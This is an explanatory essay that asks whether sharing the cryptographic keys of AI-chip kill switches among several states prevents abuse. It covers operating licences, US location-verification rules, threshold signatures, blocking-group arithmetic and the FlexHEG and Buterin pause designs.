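# Does sharing the cryptographic keys to AI chips solve the kill-switch dilemma?

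## The kill-switch dilemma and the case for sharing the keys

A kill switch for AI chips is any mechanism that lets someone other than a chip's owner stop it from working. American policy researchers have proposed versions since at least 2024, mainly to enforce export rules. People who worry about more powerful AI systems also see it as a way to halt a project whose developers would ignore an order to stop. But whoever can shut down a reckless laboratory's chips can also shut down those of a hospital or a government that has fallen out of favour. One proposed solution is for several states to share control. Each would hold part of the cryptographic key behind the switch, the software that checks the key's signatures would be public, and the states would guard the system jointly.

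### How a licence can stop a chip

An AI chip is a processor built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the work of training and running a neural network. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and the best-known maker is the American company Nvidia. Developers of the largest models link tens of thousands of these chips together in data centres. Each chip depends on firmware, low-level software stored on the chip that handles basic functions such as starting it and managing its memory and power. On a governed chip, one with a mechanism for enforcing licences or rules, the firmware would also check whether the chip has permission to run.

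A digital signature lets the firmware tell a genuine permission from a forged one. The signer generates two mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret (the private key) and shares the other (the public key). The signer then uses the private key and the message to compute a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. The chip doesn't need to keep the public key secret, because a thief who extracts it learns nothing that would help forge a permission. However, a thief who could overwrite the key, or the firmware that uses it, could bypass the check without forging a signature.

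All of this assumes that nobody can work out the private key from the public one, an assumption that will not hold indefinitely. McGuire (2026) notes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the US National Security Agency and large technology companies urged organisations in early December 2026 to upgrade their encryption, because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. A chip that stays in service for years would need a safe way to change its signature method.

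An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs to avoid being stopped or slowed down. The licensing body signs a short message that names one chip and sets a limit, then sends it to the chip's owner, who loads it onto the chip. The firmware checks the signature and confirms that the message names this chip, then lets the chip run until it reaches the limit and needs another licence.

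The limit can be a date or a quantity of computation. Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI* describes proposals from two American think tanks. RAND's "offline licensing" would allow a chip a certain number of calculations per licence. The Center for a New American Security proposed that data centres renew their licences periodically, and that the chips also produce data that let an outsider verify how much computation a training run had used. An operator who refused to report could lose the next renewal. RAND's milder "fixed set" proposal would restrict which other chips a chip may exchange data with. This would prevent a buyer from pooling many small devices into a supercomputer, and it would not disable any chip.

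An off button works only if the command reaches the chip, and a smuggler can block it by unplugging the network cable. A chip with an expiring licence stops unless it receives a newly signed one, which makes licences much better at disabling stolen hardware. But an honest owner also needs new signatures for as long as the chip is in use, and the signer can stop the chip by not providing them.

### What the switch is for, and what it gives its holder

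Theft is the simplest case. AI chips are small for their price, and if they needed licences to run, a stolen one would become useless when its current licence expired.

Washington has focused on smuggling. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and some buyers get round the restriction through third countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, as Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. The scale is unclear. Senators pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to one Singapore-based company under suspicion, and McGuire found his answers evasive. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang denied that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer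 it believed was diverting them, and admitted that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Licences would give the seller some control over chips after the sale. In Castro's example, Nvidia sells 10,000 GPUs to a technology company in India, which resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could then decline to issue further licences, and the chips would soon be useless wherever they were.

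The most ambitious use of a kill switch is to halt dangerous AI development. Suppose several governments concluded that a planned training run might produce a system its makers could not control. They could order companies at home to stop, but not a foreign project or a secret one. Unlike code and trained models, chips are hard to copy, and a large training run ties up thousands of them for weeks or months, so a body that could let chip licences lapse could disable the hardware the run needs. The switch would reach only governed chips, and the ungoverned ones that companies have already bought would keep working.

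All of these uses need a switch that the owner cannot override, which makes it a danger to the owner. A seller's hold over a chip normally weakens once the buyer has it. With a switch, the seller (or the government behind the seller) keeps a hold over every governed chip abroad and can use it within one licence period, without sending anyone across a border. The threat alone may be enough, because a ministry whose tax system and weather forecasts run on such chips will take the signer's demands seriously.

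Castro, writing in March 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made this objection on behalf of foreign buyers. American politicians had spent the preceding months worrying that China might remotely disable cars on American roads or cranes in American ports, and were arguing over the Chinese-owned app TikTok. Castro argued that they would be outraged if a foreign government tried to put a shut-off mechanism into products Americans use, so they should expect the same reaction from other countries, including close allies. This is a good argument from consistency. Castro also argued that the mechanisms would raise costs, make American chips less attractive and send revenue to foreign competitors. Sharing the keys might reassure some foreign buyers, but it would not reduce the cost of building the mechanism.

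### The dispute over the H20

The fear of a kill switch can arise even when no switch exists. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market within American export limits. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia* reports that in the summer of 2025, after Washington had lifted restrictions on the chip's sale, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a backdoor, a hidden way to bypass a system's normal protections. APH Networks' *Nvidia says its chips don’t have backdoors* reports that the summons came the week before Nvidia's public reply, and connects the dispute to an American lawmaker's proposal earlier that year to put location trackers in the company's chips.

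Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in a blog post. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* flatly denies that the company's GPUs contain any of the three and argues that they never should. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He argued that a phone's "remote wipe" is no precedent because the phone's owner chooses and controls it, whereas a switch built into a chip is a permanent flaw that hackers will look for. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* relays a press report that interpreted the post as really aimed at lawmakers in Washington, where a bill from May 2025 had left room for remote kill switches.

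The summons is weak evidence that the H20 had a backdoor, since Beijing also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips and gains from the suspicion whether or not it is true. Nvidia's denial should not reassure a buyer in China much either, because a company with a secret switch would also have denied it. The buyer has no practical way to search a chip with billions of transistors for a carefully hidden mechanism. Any scheme for sharing the keys has the same problem, which the scheme's openness about firmware and production is meant to address.

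Reber objects on technical grounds to secret backdoors and "single-point controls". A kill switch with public firmware and a key shared among several parties is not secret, and its key is not a single point of control. But Reber also objects to mechanisms beyond the user's control, and that objection applies to every kill switch, because an operating licence that the owner could override would not stop a smuggler.

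In 1993 the US government introduced the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a built-in route for official eavesdropping. NVIDIA's post cites it as a case of centralised weakness that destroyed users' confidence. But the government had split each chip's key in two and given the halves to separate agencies. Both agencies belonged to the US executive branch, so foreign users and sceptical Americans had little reason to consider them independent of each other.

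### Knowing where a chip is, and stopping it

The measures closest to adoption in the United States concern the location of chips. They are often discussed alongside kill switches, but they do something different.

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 as free software that let customers monitor the health and performance of their GPUs across data centres. It now monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool is meant to confirm which Nvidia chips a provider has, and where they are, during audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry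 and Security, which enforces export controls. Nvidia will also continue in-person checks at customers' sites. It gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that Fleet Intelligence estimates location from data that the servers report and from communication delays. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and receives the reply after a time *t*, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A round trip of one millisecond puts the chip within about 150 kilometres. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer, provided that the reply really comes from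 that chip. Real networks add further delays, and Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, but not from the Malaysian city across the strait.

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would make checks of this sort a legal requirement. The original version, from May 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on the chips the bill covered. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 extended the deadline to a year and let Commerce choose among several kinds of check, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman, who campaigns for a treaty to pause AI development, regretted the delay and also wanted a firmer duty to record where exported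 chips are, because such records could one day help to verify a treaty.

In June 2026, the Michigan congressman Bill Huizenga offered a further proposal as an amendment. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would have the Commerce Department require, within a year of enactment, that every covered AI chip sent to or within a foreign country have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The term includes location pings, periodic on-site audits and sworn accounts from trusted companies, so the mechanism need not be on the chip. Chips inside the United States would be exempt.

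Under this text, a failed check would lead to a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and perhaps to an investigation and penalties, but the chip would keep computing. Verifying a chip's location requires it to send information out, while disabling it requires firmware that stops it when permission is missing. An engineer could combine the two, for instance by issuing licences only to chips that respond from an approved country, but that would require an additional mechanism and a much larger political decision.

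Huizenga's text draws the same boundary, though not very firmly. Under one clause, nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". On a plain reading, that clause does not forbid kill switches. Another clause leaves the government's existing enforcement powers untouched. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* had already pointed out that the earlier Senate bill told two departments to study methods to "modify the functionality" of covered chips, and warned that attackers might use a location mechanism to disable them.

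There no longer seems to be much doubt that the industry can build location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this, but it announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement within three weeks.

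As of 5 December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law but had not yet passed. Negotiators were adding it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three bills that Scott agreed to attach, and describes his agreement as the last one needed. McGuire also expected Congress to pass three export-control measures before the end of the year. The final wording, including the clause on kill switches, could still differ from the June text.

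### The argument for sharing the keys

Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act both leave control in the United States, where a company collects the data and a government department audits it. That may be tolerable while the only thing at stake is knowledge of a chip's location. If chips someday need licences to operate, someone will have to sign those licences, and a single signer would bring back everything that Castro and the Chinese regulator were worried about. Sharing the keys is meant to keep the kill switch without relying on a single signer. The case for it has five premises.

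1. The danger of a kill switch is that one party, acting alone, can deny computing to others.
2. A split key makes that impossible, because only several key-holders acting together can produce a valid signature. (A key-holder is a state or body whose signature counts towards a licence or a change of rules.)
3. Open firmware and inspected production rule out a hidden switch that would bypass the shared one.
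4. The key-holders are independent of one another.
5. No other lever gives any party comparable power over other people's computing.

According to this argument, if states shared the keys, they could still stop a dangerous project together, but no single state could use the switch as its own weapon.

Much of the argument depends on Premise 1, which defines the danger as action by one party alone. Castro likewise warned that the US government could "unilaterally" shut down computing clusters. But a small state might be just as afraid of three large ones acting together, and the argument does not address that fear.

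Given that definition, premises 2 to 4 depend on one another. Mathematics can ensure that one share of a key is not enough to produce a signature, but whether one refusal is enough to block a licence depends on how many signatures the rules require. Neither safeguard is worth much if the chip also accepts another command that its maker never disclosed, as was suspected in the H20 affair. If premise 3 were false, the shared key would be worse than useless, because the other states would have accepted governed chips in the belief that they controlled them. The Clipper arrangement failed on premise 4. If a key is split among five governments and four of them sign whatever the fifth tells them to, the fifth controls the key alone.

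The first four premises are about the switch, and premise 5 is about everything else a state might do to another state's computing. Whether the argument needs premise 5 depends on what "the cost" in the conclusion refers to.

### Added power and total power

Added power is the power that exists only because of the switch. Total power is all the power one state has over another's computing, from any source. The claim that sharing the keys removes added power seems to need only premises 1 to 4. The claim that sharing leaves no state with power over another's computing also needs premise 5, which is much harder to believe.

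Suppose state A makes AI chips and state B has bought 100,000 of them, a quarter of which wear out and are replaced each year. Without a kill switch, A cannot touch the chips B already has, but it can refuse the next order. B would then have 75,000 chips after a year, 50,000 after two, and none after four. With a kill switch, A can stop all 100,000 within one licence period. The power added by the switch is the difference between that sudden stop and a four-year decline. If the key is then split among five states, including A and B, so that any three can sign a licence, A's refusal to sign no longer stops the chips, because three other states can sign instead. But A can still refuse the next order, and B would still run out of chips in four years. The argument for sharing the key therefore succeeds for added power but not for total power, because A has the same hold over B as it had without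 a switch.

Which measure matters depends on the decision B faces. If B would buy A's chips anyway and is only choosing between governed and ungoverned ones, added power is the right measure, and a well-built split key may be all the reassurance B needs. If A is asking B to join a lasting agreement on AI, and to give up building its own chips or models because control is now "shared", B should ask about total power. Control over the supply of chips gives strong leverage even without a kill switch. Richard Rudometkin, of the American computer supplier International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence, which gives Nvidia a way to check on chips, if that helped its customers get approval to buy GPUs.

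A state can also use one kind of power to gain the other. In the arrangement with five key-holders, three refusals block a licence, since the two remaining states cannot sign one. A could tell two of the others that their next orders depend on refusing to renew B's licences. If they gave in, B's 100,000 chips would stop within one licence period. The switch would have given A a power over B that did not exist before, even though A holds only one share of the key and the cryptography worked as designed.

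## Who can run chips and who can stop them under a split key

In the five-state example, A stopped B's chips by withholding its signature and needed only two other states to do the same. How easy that is depends on how the chip uses signatures and how many it requires. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes one design in enough detail to trace the process from the first request for permission to the shutdown.

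### How an embedded off-switch works

Petrie puts the licence check into the chip's circuits instead of its firmware. Each chip would contain thousands of small "security blocks". Every block would check licences independently and do a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. To run the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without breaking the jobs they do. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use roughly half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

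Each block keeps a running total, the usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers up. The rest of the process has five steps:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably by way of the chip's owner.
2. If the authoriser approves, it signs that number with its private key. The result is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key that forms part of its wiring, and checks that the licence matches the number it issued.
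4. If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block performs takes one unit off the allowance. At zero the block stops doing its job, and the chip can no longer compute properly.

The random number prevents an owner from using one licence twice. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance that a new number matches any earlier one at about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>, even after trillions of licences. Because the public key is part of the wiring, a thief can't simply overwrite it with another.

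Like any expiring licence, the design stops chips by withholding permission. This is the only reliable way to stop a chip in an unknown, shielded building with no internet connection. Engineers call it a dead man's switch, after the pedal that stops a train when the driver's foot comes off it. The drawback is that a deliberate shutdown looks exactly like a quarrel among the signers, a cut cable or a lost key, because in each case the licence doesn't arrive and the allowance runs down. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give operators time to repair a connection or carry licences in on a storage device. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would disable the chips permanently.

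Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, but recommends guarding against theft of the key by requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use it.

### Dividing a secret number

One way to arrange this is to divide the private key itself, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. A real private key is a number nearly 80 digits long, but the number 7 will do as an example.

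In this example, the secret is 7, the height of the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* at *x* = 0. The slope, 3, is chosen at random. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Each of five key-holders receives the line's height at one point. Holder 1 gets 10, and holder 2 gets 2 because 7 + 6 = 13, which leaves a remainder of 2. Holders 3, 4 and 5 get 5, 8 and 0.

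Any two holders can recover the secret, because two points determine a line. Holders 2 and 3 have heights of 2 and 5, so the line rises by 3 at each step. The secret is two steps back from holder 2's point, at 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Holder 2 alone learns nothing about the secret. For every possible secret from 0 to 10, exactly one line passes through that secret and holder 2's point, so all eleven remain equally likely. To require three holders instead of two, the person setting up the scheme adds an *x*² term, because three points determine a parabola. In general, a curve whose highest power is *k* − 1 requires *k* holders.

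This protects the key in storage but not in use. To sign a licence, the holders must pool their points on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy the 7 and sign alone from then on.

### Signing without assembling the key

A threshold signature solves this problem. Any *k* of the *n* key-holders can produce one, fewer than *k* cannot, and the private key never exists in one place. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes such schemes as a joint computation that performs the function of the ordinary algorithm while the key stays divided.

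The arithmetic is short for some signatures. In a Schnorr signature, a common type, the signer computes *r* + *c* × (private key), where *r* is a fresh random number and *c* is a number derived from the message and a disguised form of *r*. Holders 2 and 3 can compute this together without revealing their shares. The private key is the line's value at *x* = 0, which equals three times holder 2's share minus twice holder 3's share (3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, or 7 modulo 11), so each holder can compute one part of the sum. Suppose *c* is 4, and the two holders pick 5 and 9 as their random numbers.

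- Holder 2 computes 5 + 4 × 3 × 2 = 29, which is 7 modulo 11.
- Holder 3 computes 9 − 4 × 2 × 5 = −31, which is 2 modulo 11.

They publish 7 and 2, which add up to 9. A single signer with the whole key and the random number 5 + 9 = 14 would have computed 14 + 4 × 7 = 42, which is also 9 modulo 11. Neither holder has seen the other's share, because each hid its own with a random number. Real protocols use enormous numbers and add steps to catch cheating. The slides *Building MPC Wallets* describe a similar way to split a cryptocurrency key between two devices. An attacker who fully controls one device learns nothing beyond the signature, and can't use that signature for a different transaction.

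If a chip-maker created the key by drawing the line and handing out the points, it would know the secret and could quietly keep it. To avoid this, each holder can draw a random line and send every other holder one point on it. Each holder then adds the points it received to the point it kept from its own line. The sums lie on a new line, and nobody knows where that line crosses zero.

A jointly produced signature looks like any other. Brandão and Peralta require this of the threshold signatures they call for, so that existing software can verify them. A security block built to check ordinary signatures could therefore check a joint one without any change to the chip. But for the same reason, a buyer who inspects the chip can't tell whether five states share the key or one holds it. The buyer has to trust the states that helped to create the key, which do know.

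A simpler option avoids the joint computation. Each state makes its own key pair, the manufacturer stores all the public keys on the chip, and the chip counts how many valid signatures a licence carries. Everyone can then see which states signed, which a threshold signature normally hides. The chip can also apply more complicated rules, such as always requiring one particular signature. However, every block has to store and check more, and the list of signers is hard to change if it is part of the wiring. Holders of a threshold key, by contrast, can issue new shares to new members without changing the public key, but any *k* former members who kept their old shares could still sign.

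### The state of the standards

Engineers are reluctant to build cryptography into a chip before a standards body has examined it, and threshold signatures are at an early stage of that process. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Brandão and Peralta's call for researchers to submit schemes for public analysis. By mid-October NIST had collected 60 preview write-ups in three rounds. They include FROST, a well-known scheme for Schnorr signatures, several schemes for ECDSA (the signature type in Petrie's main design), and at least three for ML-DSA, a NIST standard meant to withstand quantum computers. Teams still had to submit full specifications with working code, and NIST had not yet set the deadlines. NIST's own notes on threshold Schnorr signatures have been in draft since August 2022.

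A NIST standard is therefore probably some years away, and in its call, NIST promises only reference material for future recommendations. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification of FROST in 2024, but as an informational document, not a standard. The wait for a standard need not delay a shared kill switch for long, because a chip that stores several public keys can use signatures that NIST has already standardised.

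### Why guarding against permission makes refusal easier

Suppose a chip needs signatures from *k* of *n* key-holders, and *r* of them refuse. That leaves *n* − *r* who are willing to sign. The chip stops if this number is smaller than *k*, so the smallest number of refusals that stops it is

*n* − *k* + 1.

A group of this size is a blocking group. The same formula applies whether the holders use a threshold signature or separate keys. For five key-holders, it gives these results.

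| Signatures needed to run chips (*k*) | Refusals that stop them | What one state can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Keep chips running against the wishes of the other four |
| 3 | 3 | Neither keep chips running nor stop them |
| 5 | 1 | Stop chips against the wishes of the other four |

The first two columns always add up to *n* + 1. Each extra signature required makes it harder to license a dangerous project, but also reduces by one the number of states needed to shut down a harmless one. Better cryptography can't change this, because it follows from counting.

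According to premise 2 of the argument for sharing the keys, no single party can deny computing to others under a split key, because only several key-holders together can produce a signature. The reason is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Requiring several signatures prevents one state from running chips alone, but if all five states must sign, any of them can stop the chips by refusing. Splitting the key then gives five states a kill switch instead of one. Premise 2 holds only when *k*, the number of signatures required, is smaller than *n*, the number of key-holders, so that the others can carry on without the one who refuses.

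Adding key-holders protects against both dangers, up to a point. To prevent any one state from running or stopping chips alone, both *k* and *n* − *k* + 1 must be at least 2, which requires at least three key-holders, any two of whom can sign. Preventing two states from acting together to run or stop chips requires five key-holders, with three signing, and guarding against *m* states requires 2*m* + 1. With only two key-holders, either each can license its own projects or each can stop the other's, so an agreement between two rival powers would need a third party that both trusted. These thresholds protect against misuse only if the key-holders decide independently.

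In the published work on threshold signatures, preventing forgery also matters more than preventing refusal. Brandão and Peralta require signature schemes to prevent forgery even when some participants cheat, but they accept schemes in which a cheat can make a signing session fail, so long as the designers argue that availability isn't critical. That may be a sensible choice for a company guarding its money, because a delayed payment is better than a stolen one. With a kill switch, a failed session may be what the cheat wants. If three of five must sign, a saboteur who joins a session and spoils it has more power than the table shows, unless the others can identify the saboteur and start again without it. Brandão and Peralta are particularly interested in schemes that allow this, and a chip-licensing body ought to insist on one.

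### All must sign

The arrangement at the bottom of the table comes from *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wanted a way to cut the world's available computing by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI became dangerous. Industrial AI hardware, though not consumer devices, would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed each week. By the formula, one refusal would stop the hardware within a week.

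This is a defensible choice for a pause button. If the three bodies watch for different warning signs, the chips stop as soon as one body is alarmed, and an AI developer would have to convince all three to keep going. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, mention a similar argument for letting any major power veto the whole industry's operations. The argument is that development with possibly existential consequences should have the consent of everyone with a major stake in it.

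But requiring all three signatures also gives each body enormous bargaining power. One that wanted something unrelated to AI could threaten not to sign, and the other two could do nothing about it. Anyone who builds a business on the hardware has to plan for a refusal or an ordinary failure, so Buterin seems too optimistic in expecting the mere existence of the button to do developers little harm until a critical moment. Suppose each body missed its deadline in one week out of a hundred, at random. The world's AI hardware would then be idle for about three weeks in every hundred. With five bodies, any three of which could sign, the same rate of failure would stop it in about one week out of 100,000.

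### Any one may sign

Aarne and Petrie consider the opposite choice in their work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a proposed open design in which a security processor attached to an AI chip enforces rules that several states have agreed on. One safeguard they suggest against abuse is for chips to accept an operating licence from any one of a set of major states. With five such states, *k* is 1 and the blocking group is 5, so all five would have to agree before anyone's chips could be disabled.

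This arrangement addresses foreign buyers' fear that Washington could shut down their chips on its own. An Indian company that had fallen out with the United States could get its licences from France or China. But a government that accepts such a scheme gives up the power to shut chips down by itself. If China were one of the licensing states, it could license smuggled chips, like the resold GPUs in Castro's example. The arrangement would therefore be of little use for enforcing export controls, the purpose behind most American interest in these mechanisms.

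It would do no better against a reckless project with a powerful sponsor, because the sponsor could license the project itself. It could stop only projects that no major state is willing to protect, such as one run by a criminal group. Key theft also becomes a greater danger, because a thief who wanted to run unlicensed chips would need only one state's key and could choose the state with the worst security.

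### Unanimous rules with an expiry date

The most elaborate FlexHEG arrangement uses different thresholds for different decisions. Under it, the states agree on rules that the chips enforce automatically, such as a limit on certain kinds of training, and no one has to license each chip's work. Aarne and Petrie call the states that control the rules "approvers". The manufacturer stores the approvers' public keys in the security processor during assembly.

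Changing the rules requires a firmware update that every approver must sign. Any one approver can therefore block a change, which leaves the old rules in force. The formula gives a blocking group of 1, as it does for Buterin's weekly signatures, but the effect is much less drastic here because the chips keep running by default.

Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity because a majority could write rules against a minority. A rule that slowed down one type of chip, for example, might look neutral but hurt mainly the state that used it. They note that a major state would want enough votes to block such a rule, and they put that number at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. If there are five votes (*n*) and a rule needs three (*k*) to pass, two refusals still leave three votes in favour, so blocking the rule takes three refusals.

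Requiring unanimity also lets the most risk-tolerant approver limit how strict the rules can be, so a state that sponsors a dangerous project can veto the rule that would stop it. Adding approvers makes abuse harder but worsens this problem.

The scheme so far has no way to make owners install a new rule they dislike. Each update would therefore expire after a set time, perhaps three months, measured by a clock on the device. The device would then lock until its owner installed a current version (or, in some variants, fall back to a guaranteed minimum of computing). But this brings back the dead man's switch, because every device would lock if the approvers couldn't agree on the next update. Any approver could also demand concessions in return for signing. Aarne and Petrie point out how dangerous this would be if one approver had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips.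 It could refuse to sign and keep computing while everyone else's devices locked.

Their remedy is to let fewer approvers extend the current update. If a simple majority is enough, three of five approvers can keep the existing rules in force, and they lapse only if three refuse (the middle row of the table). With only three approvers, two must sign an extension and two can block it, so two states could still make demands of the third.

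If a single approver could extend the rules, it could evade a stricter update. Suppose all the approvers sign such an update after discovering a new danger. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old version and uses it in some of its own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that a newer update exists, so they keep working under the old rules. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder but brings back hostage-taking.

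Aarne and Petrie suggest other defences. A chip could prove to outsiders which version it runs and refuse to go back to an older one, although a cheating state might claim that the chips in its secret data centre had been lost in transit. Or each approver could keep its signing key inside a security processor that numbered everything it signed and refused to sign two conflicting versions, though the details still need research. Of the published arrangements, this one has the most that could go wrong, but it also comes closest to what the argument for sharing requires, because with five approvers no state could shut the system down or loosen the rules alone.

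### One licence for everyone, or one for each chip

Counting refusals shows how many states it takes to stop chips, but not whose chips stop. That depends on what the signed message says.

Buterin's weekly signatures would be the same for every device. In effect, the signed message would be "AI hardware may run this week". A signature is only a number, so if the three bodies signed for their friends, their enemies could copy the signature and use it too. Buterin calls this "all-or-nothing" and values it partly because it would make it hard to exempt the military. It would also discourage blackmail, because a state that wanted to stop a rival's chips would have to stop its own as well.

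In Petrie's design, by contrast, each licence is valid for only one random number from one security block. The number doesn't identify the chip's owner, but an authoriser that wants to refuse smugglers has to find out who is requesting the licence, and it can then refuse anyone it likes. A's pressure on two other states in the five-state example depended on such licences, because they let the three states stop B's 100,000 chips while everyone else's kept running. With a common licence, A and its two partners would have shut down their own data centres along with B's.

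A common licence protects a victim only if the victim can obtain it. Three of five states could sign one in private, distribute it among their own data centres and keep it from the other two. Keeping it secret would be hard if thousands of operators had copies, since any of them could leak it, but a small alliance might manage it for a few weeks. Buterin mentions an optional safeguard that would make the hardware also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. A state worried about exclusion should treat this safeguard as a requirement.

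The chip also needs to tell an old common licence from a new one. Petrie's random numbers do this without a clock, but they make every licence different, so a common licence has to carry a date or a serial number instead. If the chip only checked that it hadn't used a serial number before, an owner could stockpile idle chips and run them during a pause on last year's unused licences. A date prevents this only if the chip has a clock that its owner can't turn back.

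One signature a week is far less work than signing for every block. Petrie's calculation of how often random numbers might repeat assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each, and two licences per block per day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second, and several states would have to cooperate on each one. The authorisers could sign large batches of numbers at once, but each block would then need more circuitry.

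A message sent to all devices can still single someone out through its content. For example, a FlexHEG rule could slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country. Petrie suggests using different signing keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key doesn't unlock them all. But if each batch goes to a different region, the key-holders can also single out a region by letting its licences lapse while renewing the rest.

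But most uses of the switch require singling out particular chips. A common licence can't disable a stolen chip, because the thief can copy the licence from the public record. It also can't stop one reckless laboratory without stopping every hospital that uses the same kind of chip. Only a general pause, the use Buterin had in mind, works without the power to choose a target.

A chip could require both a common weekly licence, issued jointly by any three of five states, and its own licence, issued by any one of them. Three states could then pause all chips, including their own, by withholding the common licence, while shutting down a particular owner would require all five to refuse. Stolen chips would stop if no state would license them. A dangerous project backed by a major state would keep running until three states were alarmed enough to switch off their own chips too.

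## Open firmware and the risk of a hidden second switch

Counting signatures and refusals is only useful if nothing else can stop the chip. A maker that had built in a secret stop command could shut the chip down alone, whatever the key-holders decided. Premise 3 of the argument for sharing the keys, that open firmware and inspected production rule this out, combines four claims:

1. The published code contains no hidden switch.
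2. The chip runs that code and no other.
3. The circuits on the chip match the published design.
4. Nothing else in the AI chip, or on the board around it, can disable it.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and publishing the firmware helps directly only with whether the code is sound.

### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

The FlexHEG proposal goes further towards openness than any product on sale. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed case, the secure enclosure, along with FlexHEG's security processor, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip pass through this processor, which checks them against the agreed rules and can block them. The processor's design and firmware would be public.

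The enclosure stops the owner from reaching inside and bypassing the processor. If its sensors detect an attempt to open it, the enclosure erases the secret keys and, in some versions, permanently disables the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, judge that the best existing enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states could probably defeat them.

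An enclosure that can destroy the chip is a second kill switch, though a disclosed one. Petrie and colleagues would keep the destruction mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The precaution is sensible, but buyers would have to check that the manufacturer had taken it.

### Whether the published code is sound

OpenTitan and Caliptra show that engineers can build serious security hardware in the open. Both are "roots of trust", small circuits that protect a device's keys and check its firmware before it runs.

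OpenTitan is further along as a product. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebook laptops containing the chip were on sale and that Google expected to begin using it in its data centres later in the year. The project runs more than 40,000 tests every night, and anyone can study the design or have a factory make it. Outsiders have also tested the finished chips. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* reports that the German research institute's work led to several hardening measures, which suggests that the project's own tests were not enough.

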